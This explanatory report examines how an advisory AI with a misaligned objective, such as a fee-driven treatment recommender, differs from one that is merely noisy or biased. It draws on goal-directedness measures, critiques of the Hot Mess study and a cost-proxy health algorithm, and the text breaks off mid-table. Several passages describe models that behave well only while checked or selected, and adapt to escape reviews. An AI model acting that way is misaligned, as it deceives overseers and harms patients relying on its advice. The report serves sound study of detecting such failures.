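# Misaligned objectives in advisory AI and how they differ from ordinary error

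## What an advisory system is and the ways its advice can be wrong

An advisory AI system gives information or recommendations to a person or organisation, the *decision-maker*, who makes the choice. Doctors consult such systems about treatments, banks about loan applications, and chatbot users about money, law and health. Some of the advice is wrong through ordinary error, because the system makes a one-off mistake or learned from data that misrepresent the case at hand. Other advice is wrong because the system's training or set-up favoured outputs that achieve something the decision-maker never asked for, such as a sale or a pleased customer. The system then has a *misaligned objective*, and its mistakes tend to favour the outcome that the objective rewards. A doctor who suspects a one-off mistake can ask again, but asking again does not correct a misaligned objective.

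### Advice and action

US medical regulation provides a usable boundary between advising and deciding. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which medical software it regulates as a device. It describes programs that give health professionals recommendations to inform or influence a decision. The makers of these programs do not intend them to replace or direct the professional's judgment. A program that ranks treatments for a patient with an irregular heartbeat fits this description. Under the guidance, the professional should also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review.

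That exclusion matters outside medicine too, because a manager who approves every recommendation unread only nominally makes the final decision. The FDA calls the underlying tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions *automation bias*. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something because no alert came up.

An advisory system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading AI agents that companies build for their own use, treats the human's final decision as a defining property of decision support, so it rates such systems low on autonomy. Its worked example is still rated high-risk, because clinical and financial advisory systems may handle regulated data.

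A system that acts by itself would place the order or book the operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, rates the risks of such agents as higher because people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm. An adviser can do harm only through a person's decision, which gives that person a chance to stop it. Because a misaligned adviser does its damage by influencing people, studying bad advice partly means studying how people respond to advice.

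The example from here on is a clinic where a language model reads a patient's record and recommends treatment A or treatment B, with a short explanation. A doctor reads the recommendation and prescribes. Some patients do better on A and others on B.

### Whose aims can differ

The doctor is the decision-maker, but the patient lives with the result and may dread a side effect that the doctor considers minor. The clinic, as the deploying organisation, pays for the system, configures it, and may have a cheap supply contract for A. The developer trained the model and wants the clinic to renew its subscription. The trained model also belongs on the list, although it is not a person or an organisation, because training can produce a system whose outputs serve an end that none of these parties chose.

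Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the developer is present in every exchange between a user and an AI adviser, though discussions of AI advice often leave it out. The developer keeps control over the system's behaviour, memory and later revisions, while users cannot inspect the training data or check that the system works in their interest. Where one company develops a system and another deploys it, Lange assigns the duties to whichever party controls the relevant choice. In the clinic, the developer would therefore answer for what the training rewarded, and the clinic for any monitoring it controls.

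*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise treats alignment as a relation among four parties (the AI system, its user, the developer and society) and lists the ways a system can favour one to the detriment of another. The favoured party can be the user, as when a system serves a doctor by always recommending whichever treatment means less paperwork, leaving the patient worse off.

Whether cases like that count as misalignment depends on the definition. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) counts an AI as misaligned whenever it chooses by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans, which would include the patient. This report uses a narrower definition, under which an objective is misaligned when it ranks some options differently from the decision-maker's own considered concerns. The two definitions mostly agree if the doctor cares about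 the patient. If the doctor doesn't, a system can be misaligned under the broader definition but not under the narrower one.

The definition includes the word "considered" because people can want different things at once. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes alignment with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. If the doctor types the instruction "recommend the cheaper treatment", the intention is probably "the cheaper one, if they work about equally well". The doctor's prescribing history may reveal a habit of choosing A, which the doctor might, on reflection, want to drop. Considered concerns are the ones the doctor would still hold after that reflection, so a system can follow an instruction exactly and still have a misaligned objective.

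An adviser also usually has information that the decision-maker lacks. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the economic model of a principal who relies on an agent, and traces misalignment to mis-specified objectives and unequal information between the people and the AI. The second condition holds by design in the clinic, where the system is used because the doctor has not read every trial of A and B.

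### How a language model comes to give the advice it gives

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called *weights*, determine what it outputs. Training adjusts the weights whenever the output misses a target, without anyone writing the rules by which the model picks A over B.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous quantity of writing to predict each next word or word fragment from what came before. The writing includes medical textbooks, drug advertisements, and arguments on patient forums. The model becomes able to continue any of them, and nothing at this stage favors good advice over bad.

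Post-training narrows the range of answers the model is likely to give. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers, then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers, a second model that predicts what those people would prefer, or an automatic check such as a software test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

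The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as a selection process. Patterns of computation inside the network that lead to well-rewarded actions gain influence over later actions, and other patterns lose it. In the essay's main example, a coding model earns reward for passing tests, some of which are faulty, and for getting high ratings from a scoring model. A pattern aimed only at passing the correct tests earns less than one that passes the faulty tests too. Training therefore favours the second pattern, whatever the developers intended, because it selects for reward, which is a proxy for what they want.

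The organisation that deploys the system can also influence its advice by putting standing instructions in front of every conversation, supplying documents for the model to draw on, or training the model further. Any of these can introduce an objective.

At each step, a language model computes probabilities for the possible next words, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same patient record can therefore produce "A" this morning and "B" this afternoon, even though the model has not changed.

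### What it means to say that a model has an objective

Here, a system's *objective* means what its outputs are in effect selected to achieve, whether or not anyone wrote it down. When we attribute an objective to a system, we predict how it will behave across many situations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals in order to predict what it will do.

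MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, at even odds. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how far it "has the goal" of getting cheese, they take a family of imaginary cheese-seekers, ranging from hopeless to perfect and otherwise as random as possible, and find the member that best predicts the real mouse. Then they compare its predictions with a coin's:

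goal-directedness = (average log-probability that the best-fitting goal-seeker gives to the actual choices) − (the same average for uniform guessing)

For this mouse, the sum is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that wanders at random scores zero.

The same method applies in the clinic. Suppose A is better for half the patients and B for the other half, and the system picks the better treatment 80% of the time in each group. It scores 0.19 for the goal "recommend what is better for this patient", the same as the mouse, and zero for the goal "recommend A", because it recommends A exactly half the time. A system that recommends A to everyone scores zero for the first goal and 0.69 for the second.

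None of this requires the model to want anything. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise uses "motivation" as a description of input and output that helps with prediction, without claiming that any mechanism inside the model resembles a motivation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that current systems can support such "as-if" descriptions but warns against reading them as evidence of real intentions, which would need separate support.

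Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measuring goal-directedness is less objective than it looks, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and the modeller chose that model. A mouse's path through a maze to a piece of cheese is consistent with wanting that piece, wanting any cheese, or wanting relief from hunger. Similarly, in a clinic, a system that recommends treatment A to everyone fits "recommend A" and "recommend whatever earns the developer a fee" equally well, as long as A is the treatment with the fee.

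This seems right as an argument against inferring a model's one true goal from its behaviour. But a doctor only needs to know which candidate objective will predict the advice in new cases. The choice between descriptions matters there, because "recommend A" and "recommend whatever earns a fee" predict different advice once the fee moves to B. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on selection, argues more generally that behaviour that looks identical in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

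A good track record is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that successful behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, since a system with the wrong objective may look helpful because being helpful serves that objective. The fee-driven system at the clinic can look helpful without any such strategy, because its advice is good for every patient who should have A.

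### Splitting error into parts

Statistics has an older way of sorting mistakes, which says nothing about goals. If an adviser estimates a quantity many times over, its expected squared error breaks into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

*Bias* is error in one direction that remains after averaging an adviser's attempts, whatever its cause. The word does not imply prejudice here. *Variance*, or random error, is how widely the attempts scatter around their average. *Irreducible noise* is scatter in the thing the adviser is trying to predict.

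Suppose a patient's chance of recovery is 4 percentage points lower on treatment A than on treatment B, so A's true advantage is −4. The system estimates this advantage and recommends A if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the estimate is equally likely to be −1, 2 or 5. The average estimate is 2, which is 6 too high, so the squared bias is 36. The estimates differ from their average by −3, 0 and 3, so the variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The squared bias and the variance add up to 42, which is also the average of the three squared errors (9, 36 and 81).

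The clinic never observes the true −4, only follow-up figures that are equally likely to be −2 or −6. Measuring the estimates against those figures adds another 4, which even a perfect adviser could not avoid, and brings the total to 46.

An answer can have some squared error and still lead to good advice. The answer of −1 is off by 3 points, but the system still correctly recommends B. The other two answers lead to the patient getting A.

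Textbooks usually measure the scatter by training many models on different samples of data. A clinic has only one model, so a method from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) fits better. *The Hot Mess of AI* kept each model fixed and asked it the same question repeatedly, at least 30 times in most tests. It also tested averaging with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, on difficult science questions. As more answers were averaged, up to 32 at a time, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. In the clinic, averaging three independent answers would cut the variance from 6 to 2 and leave the 36 from bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues could set irreducible noise to zero because their exam questions have definite answers, which patients' cases seldom do.

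### One wrong recommendation, three possible causes

The doctor asks about this patient, who should get B, and the system recommends A. It adds that the evidence for A is stronger in patients like this one.

The error may have been random. The system's estimates are right on average, and it would have recommended B nine times out of ten, but this time it recommended A. Or the system may overestimate A by a fixed amount for every patient, because the trials it learned from enrolled younger patients, who tolerate A better. A third possibility is that the developer earns a fee on each course of A, and post-training rewarded conversations that ended in a prescription for it. In that case, the network may even contain accurate estimates for both treatments and still recommend A.

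When a system is opaque and its objectives are imperfect, users may be unable to tell whether a recommendation is merely noisy, systematically biased or actively harmful, according to *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026), an economic study of how to use advice from a source that may be misaligned. The recommendation can be worded identically in all three cases.

Suppose that 90% of the systems the clinic might have bought are sound apart from occasional slips, 8% overestimate A, and 2% have an objective that rewards A. For this patient, a sound system recommends A one time in ten, and the other two kinds always do. After one wrong recommendation, the probabilities of the three kinds become about 47%, 42% and 11%. The doctor has good reason to be more suspicious than before, though a slip is still the most likely single explanation. But overestimation is still four times as probable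 as a misaligned objective, because both kinds of system were certain to recommend A for this patient.

The doctor may not even know whether the recommendation was wrong, since a patient can recover on A anyway or do badly on a treatment that was the right choice. Repeating the question would help expose a slip. To tell whether the overestimate or the fee was the cause, the clinic needs cases in which the two would lead to different advice.

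## How a wrong objective differs from random error and from bias

An error rate shows neither what caused the errors nor how much harm they did. According to *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the same overall error in language models' output can come from a fixable choice of model or prompt, from a bias that many models share, or from cases that are simply hard. A misaligned objective can also produce the same error rate, and the resulting mistakes may do far more harm.

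### Three advisers that each make 100 mistakes

Suppose the clinic makes 1,000 decisions between treatments A and B. In 100 of them the patient is seriously ill and B is much better, so prescribing A does 50 points of harm on the clinic's scale. The other 900 cases are minor, and a wrong choice does 5 points of harm. A is better in 800 of the minor cases and B in the other 100. These numbers are invented. Each of the three advisers below gets 100 of the 1,000 decisions wrong.

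The noisy adviser makes a mistake in one case out of ten, whether the case is serious or minor. On average, it makes 10 mistakes in serious cases and 90 in minor ones, for an expected loss of 10 × 50 + 90 × 5 = 950.

The biased adviser overestimates A by 6 points every time. This changes its recommendation only where B is better by less than 6 points. That happens in the 100 minor cases where B is better by 5, so the total loss is 500 points.

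The fee-driven adviser's developer earns a fee on A when the patient is seriously ill. Training made that fee count as 60 extra points in A's favour, which outweighs B's real advantage of 50 points. The adviser therefore recommends A to all 100 serious patients, for a total loss of 5,000 points, while its advice on minor cases is faultless.

| Adviser | Mistakes in serious cases | Mistakes in minor cases | Expected loss |
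|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 10 | 90 | 950 |
| Biased | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Fee-driven | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |

A misaligned adviser's errors follow its interest, and the figure of 5,000 depends on the assumption that in this clinic the interest is largest where the stakes are highest. That is plausible if serious illness calls for expensive treatment and the fee is a percentage of the price. But if the developer had earned its fee on 100 minor cases instead, the loss would have been 500, the same as for the biased adviser. A fee unrelated to the stakes would have caused about the same loss as random slips.

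The other two figures also depend on assumptions. If the noisy adviser's errors came from modest scatter in its estimates, they would mostly affect close calls, and its loss would be nearer 500. The biased adviser does little damage because its bias is small and constant, so an overestimate of 6 points can never cause a mistake that loses more than 6 points. But a bias can also be largest for the sickest patients, for example if the trials of A left out frail people. A cluster of serious mistakes should therefore make the clinic suspicious, but it does not prove that the adviser has a misaligned objective.

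### Whether averaging helps

Asking several advisers and following the majority works well against independent random errors. If three advisers each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two err together:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A majority vote among three copies of the randomly erring adviser lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if their errors are independent. With three copies of the fee-driven adviser, the rate stays at 10% because all three recommend A to the same 100 patients. It also stays at 10% with three copies of the biased adviser, so when voting doesn't reduce errors, the clinic can't tell from that result whether its adviser is fee-driven or biased.

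Most real panels fall between fully independent advisers and identical copies. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a vote among models that partly share a hidden source of error, and the shared part sets a minimum error rate that extra voters cannot reduce. Suppose each adviser has a 10% error rate, and the hidden scores that determine whether each one errs have a correlation of 0.5. By the paper's formula, a vote among even an unlimited number of them would be wrong about 3.5% of the time, which is worse than a vote among three independent advisers with the same individual error rate.

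Language models share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to a range of models and found that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select that answer. The models seem to have shared misconceptions, and nothing suggests that any of them had the objective of getting Colombian law wrong.

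Buying the second adviser from another company helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do models that are individually more accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

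rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two advisers that each err 10% of the time share an error in 1% of cases if their errors are uncorrelated, and in 10% if their errors always coincide. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At a 10% error rate, that difference would lower shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3% of cases. The measured improvement was about as small, from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and it disappeared with a different way of reading the models' verdicts. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than the mix of families.

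Choosing the models more carefully can do somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected panels by an estimate of how differently their members produce answers. The selected panels gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard exam. On that exam, the selected panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer and got slightly fewer right, so the gain came from withholding answers. That could still be useful in a clinic, where a doctor who sees that the panel is split knows to look more closely.

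Unlike a shared misconception, a fee may influence only one developer, so adding other advisers can help. Suppose the clinic puts the fee-driven adviser on a panel with two independent, sound advisers that each err 10% of the time. For a serious patient, the panel is wrong whenever either sound adviser errs, which happens 19% of the time. That is far above the 2.8% for a panel of three sound advisers, but the fee-driven adviser alone would be wrong every time. The improvement disappears if the manufacturer of A pays all three developers.

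Repeating a question is still worthwhile because AI systems still make random errors. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran AI agents on 50 identical tasks and found that scores varied on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest agent and 46% for the least steady. Some scores rose and others fell, nearly cancelling out in the average, so an overall score would have hidden the changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also found that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

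The clinic can also look for contradictions by asking whether A is better than B for a patient and, separately, whether B is better than A. If the adviser answers yes both times, the clinic knows that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing which treatment is better. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims to find a minimum rate of shared error. Their method misses any error in which the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The biased adviser and the fee-driven adviser would both make this kind of error, since their answers are consistent but wrong.

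### Whether a fixed correction works

If follow-up data show that the biased adviser overestimates A by 6 points, the clinic can subtract 6 from every estimate, which removes all 100 mistakes. A fixed correction can't remove the noisy adviser's mistakes, because their direction varies.

The same subtraction makes the fee-driven adviser worse. The fee adds 60 points to A in 100 cases and nothing in the other 900, which also averages 6 points per case. After the clinic subtracts 6, A still has 54 extra points with the serious patients, enough to beat B's real advantage of 50, so all 100 still get A. In the 800 minor cases where A is better by 5 points, A's estimated advantage becomes −1, so the advice switches to B. The adviser now makes 900 mistakes, and the total loss rises from 5,000 to 9,000 points.

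Correcting only the serious cases by 60 points would work, but the clinic would have to know which cases carry the fee and how much weight the fee has. It would also have to notice when the developer changed its prices and retrained the system. If the fee moved from A to B, the old correction would push the advice further in the wrong direction.

Ordinary bias can vary between patients too. An adviser that learned from trials of younger people might overestimate treatment A by 2 points for a patient of 40 and by 15 for one of 80. The clinic could correct this using age, since each patient's age is in the record and the clinic can study how age affects treatment. If the error depends on a fee, the clinic may lack the information to correct it, because the size of the fee depends on a contract that may not be in the medical data.

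### Checks and adversarial errors

The advisers described so far make the same mistakes whether or not anyone checks them. A learning system's mistakes may depend on whether anyone is checking. In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano recommends designing systems to withstand a few *adversarial* errors, which come at the worst possible time, as though an opponent had chosen it.

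The recommendation applies even if the system is not hostile. For some learning methods, researchers can prove that a system will make only a limited number of mistakes before it learns a task, but these proofs provide little information about when the mistakes will happen. Training data always leave out some situations, and one of those may be the most important.

The limit on mistakes is also looser than it sounds. Suppose a person checks a random 1% of a system's decisions, and the system learns only from those checks. On average, the system will make 99 unchecked bad decisions before the reviewer catches one. If a guarantee of "at most ten mistakes" covers only the mistakes the system gets feedback on, it would allow about 1,000 bad decisions.

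These are averages, and a clinic could easily do worse. If it reviewed a random 1% of the fee-driven adviser's recommendations, the chance of missing all 100 wrong ones would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even catching an error helps only if something changes as a result. A frozen model, which no longer learns, will repeat the error for the next patient.

Christiano gives an example in which regular checking fails almost completely. Someone asks a system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, they ask the same question about each half of the range, see whether the answers fit together, choose one half at random and repeat until a single number is left. They then check by hand whether that number is prime. Suppose the system's only false belief is that 1 is prime. Its answer for the full range is wrong, but the check has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of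 exposing the mistake, because the random choices must lead to the number 1.

He proposes reviewing the cases most likely to be surprising. In the clinic, the seriousness of a case is a good guide to which those are. Ten reviews chosen at random from the 1,000 decisions would catch one of the fee-driven adviser's mistakes on average, whereas ten reviews of serious cases would catch ten. Reviewing only serious cases would catch none of the biased adviser's mistakes, which are all in minor cases, but missing them does the least harm.

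Christiano then describes a possibility he calls very weird. Training keeps the models that do well. A model could do well by having the properties its developers want, or by behaving well only for as long as this keeps it from being replaced. The two kinds of model would look alike during training, but the second could change its behaviour once the selection stopped. He compares this to aliens who breed humans to solve puzzles. The humans might solve them diligently for generations while still caring about other things, then deliberately give a bad answer once they learned what the puzzles were for. He doesn't know whether anything like this could happen.

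A milder form of adaptation needs no such foresight. If the developer updates the adviser using only the cases that doctors review, training can favour good advice in cases that resemble the reviewed ones and fee-earning advice everywhere else. This requires a clue that separates the two groups, such as the time of day or a phrase in the request, so it can't happen if cases are reviewed at random and nothing visible marks them. Christiano also suggests continuing to select among models after deployment, favouring those that don't misbehave in checked cases, although he notes that the process can get stuck.

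If an adviser adapted to checks, that would be strong evidence against ordinary error, because slips and gaps in medical knowledge don't depend on who is watching. But an adviser can have a misaligned objective without adapting. For example, the fee-driven adviser in the table recommends A to every serious patient.

### The Hot Mess study

Consistency might seem to offer a shortcut. If slips vary and a misaligned objective pushes steadily in one direction, then perhaps the clinic could ask the same question many times and treat a steady error as a sign of misalignment. Hägele and colleagues built *The Hot Mess of AI* around a similar idea. From the squared bias and variance of each model's answers, they calculated what they call *error-incoherence*:

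error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The score runs from 0, when all of the error is consistent, to 1, when all of it varies between attempts. The system from the earlier example, with a squared bias of 36 and a variance of 6, scores 6/42, or about 0.14.

The tests covered science and general-knowledge exams, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as its own survival. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The researchers collected 30 answers to each exam question, three for each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as the randomness in choosing words. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function.

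In every setting, errors became more variable as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length and compared the two halves. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, even though both halves were about equally accurate. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models.

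A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests a different explanation for the comparison within questions, which is that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The result would then reflect a property of the questions and reveal little about the models. This objection seems fair about the cause, but the correlation remains, so a doctor who sees unusually long reasoning behind a recommendation still has some reason to ask again and compare the answers.

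The results on model size are less certain. Hägele and colleagues reported that larger models' errors became more consistent on easy questions and, in some settings, less consistent on hard ones. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, traced part of this pattern to the measure. They ran made-up answers through the original study's code. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine and a wrong one once gets an error-incoherence of 1.000, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once gets 0.125. So the score can rise just because a model has stopped being consistently wrong, even if its answers vary no more than before.

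Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data for three families of open-weight models with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. This undercuts the claim that larger models are less consistent. Graham and colleagues did not retest the separate finding about longer reasoning.

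### Consistent errors without a misaligned objective

Hägele and colleagues interpret failures dominated by bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and say failures dominated by variance look more like industrial accidents. They conclude that future AI failures may more often resemble accidents.

The Colombian law results show why bias is a poor stand-in for misalignment. When models repeatedly choose the same wrong answer because they share a misconception, their error is mostly bias, and no objective is needed to explain it. RobertM makes this objection to the experiment with small models in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that those models missed the minimum because they lacked the ability to find it, so their consistent error was not evidence of a propensity to aim elsewhere. RobertM adds that a broken model that always outputs the same answer would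 count as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, agreed on this last point.

The paper splits bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. The fee-driven adviser's errors come from the second part, because its training rewarded fees. Hägele and colleagues believed that this part was negligible in their tasks, because the exams and software tests had well-defined right answers, but they warned that it could come to dominate in more capable models whose training objectives are poorly specified. Their experiments therefore mostly showed how models fail at tasks when they have the right objective, and we can learn little from them about how often an adviser in a clinic will have the wrong one.

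One commenter on RobertM's post argued that a highly capable system with a wrong objective would normally know its best option and choose it every time. If so, inconsistent errors are some evidence against a misaligned objective, even though consistent errors don't establish one. This seems right for many cases, including a fee that always favours A. But another commenter pointed out that the best strategy sometimes requires randomness, as in poker. A fee might also influence an adviser only weakly, changing its recommendation to A on some attempts and not on others.

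Another criticism, from RobertM, was that the study assumes away systems that conceal their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. That is true once the system acts on its objective, but if it behaves well during a test, it produces few errors to divide into bias and variance. Sohl-Dickstein conceded that the blog post accompanying the paper had been sloppy. In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the result on long tasks their most robust and acknowledge that their method can measure little about hidden objectives.

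Results from newer models complicate the comparison further. Graham and colleagues put 175 clear questions to 16 models, up to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Each question was either high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They collected 20 answers to each and used another model to sort them into incompatible positions. The models gave an average of about 1.06 positions per question, so they rarely contradicted themselves. The researchers chose the questions to rule out ambiguity and indifference, so the result is compatible with the large swings that other tests find on long and difficult tasks.

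The same study found much more contradiction in models that researchers had deliberately trained on narrow sets of bad examples. One of these, trained to write insecure code, gave conflicting advice in a medical emergency. Training that introduces a bad tendency can therefore make a model erratic, so a clinic cannot rule out a misaligned objective just because the errors vary. Two other models had learned to give politically slanted answers to economics questions. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of harmless material into the training data, these models became as consistent as the model they started from.

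### Changing the interest while holding the facts constant

With a small change to the clinic example, the fee-driven adviser and the biased adviser produce identical records. Suppose the developer earns the same fee on every course of A, and the fee has a weight of 6 points. The fee-driven adviser now adds 6 points to A for every patient, as the biased adviser does, and makes the same 100 mistakes in the same minor cases. Voting doesn't correct either adviser, but subtracting 6 points from A corrects both. The clinic therefore cannot tell from these 1,000 decisions which adviser it has.

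Suppose the fee moves to B and the fee-driven adviser responds to the change, while the patients and the medical evidence stay the same. The biased adviser still recommends A in 900 cases. The fee-driven adviser now adds 6 points to B instead of A. This reverses the 800 cases where A is really better by 5, so it recommends B to all 1,000 patients.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Applied to advice, this gives a *counterfactual criterion*: a system's advice serves an interest if the advice would change when the interest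 changed but the facts about the decision stayed the same.

The system has to have some way of responding, though. Kenton and colleagues describe a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat works as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so it counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. They make the same point about trained systems, which usually adapt only if someone retrains them in the new conditions.

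In the clinic, a fee can affect advice in two ways. The system may read about the fee in its instructions, in which case editing them can change the advice at once. Or past training may have rewarded prescriptions of A, and the trained model may contain no reference to the fee. Without further training, that model would keep recommending A after the fee moved to B, just like the biased adviser. To apply the criterion, someone would have to repeat the training with the fee on B and compare the two models. An adviser that passes a swap test on its instructions could still have an objective left over from training.

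Random variation can also make advice appear to respond to the interest when it doesn't, so the clinic needs to separate the two. Graham and colleagues provide a way to do this. They asked 20 factual questions in three versions, two of which added an irrelevant cue, such as the offer of a tip or the information that the user sells the product in question. They then divided the total spread of answers, measured as entropy, into two parts:

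total spread = spread between versions + average spread within a version

The three causes of error look alike in a single wrong recommendation, but they give different results when someone asks the clinic's system about the same patient many times, half the time with the fee on A and half with the fee on B. An adviser that picks a treatment by coin toss has a total spread of 0.69, all of it within each version of the question. An adviser that always recommends the treatment with the fee has the same total spread, but all of it is between the two versions. A biased adviser that always recommends A has no spread.

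In the actual experiment, the current commercial models varied very little, either within or between versions. Where models varied appreciably, most of the variation was within versions. This is mildly reassuring about tips and flattery, but the questions had well-known answers, and none of the cues involved a payment to the model's developer.

Theoretical work on inferring goals from behaviour supports changing the conditions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an observer who watches an agent act optimally and tries to work out its goal. In one fixed environment, infinitely many goals can explain the same behaviour. If the observer can freely redesign the environment, a few experiments are enough to recover the goal, apart from its units and a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021),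 in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a related result for agents whose choices are partly random: behaviour in environments that are different enough can reveal the goal up to a constant.

Both results assume a particular relationship between the agent's goal and its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It treats behaviour as the product of a goal and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the goal into actions, mistakes included. It shows that any goal can fit any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. An adviser that recommends A to everyone could be competently promoting A, trying to avoid A and failing every time, or simply outputting "A" with no goal. More observations, even across many environments, do not establish which explanation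 is right. Neither does a preference for simple explanations, since some of the absurd ones are very simple.

The clinic therefore has to assume that a patient's response to A does not depend on who pays the developer. It also has to make sure that the fee carries no medical information. If manufacturers tended to pay fees on their weaker products, a sound adviser could reasonably recommend A less often after learning of the fee. If both conditions hold, advice that changes with the fee is responding to something other than the patient's needs. This could also happen if the system is trying to help but treats any mention of a supply contract as an endorsement. The doctor would still have the same reason not to follow the advice.

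## How optimising a stand-in measure leads to harmful advice

An adviser can end up with a misaligned objective even if nobody pays a fee. Developers often cannot measure what a decision-maker cares about, so they train the system on something they can measure, such as the cost of a patient's care or a user's rating of an answer. This *stand-in measure*, called a proxy in the literature, can follow the real goal closely in most cases and still lead to bad advice, because training and selection favour whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong.

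### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with data from a large academic hospital.

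The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme. The hospital asked doctors whether their patients above the 55th percentile would benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so patients with the same score had different needs.

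The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, probably in part because of barriers to care and lower trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are, and improving its accuracy would not fix this.

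Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
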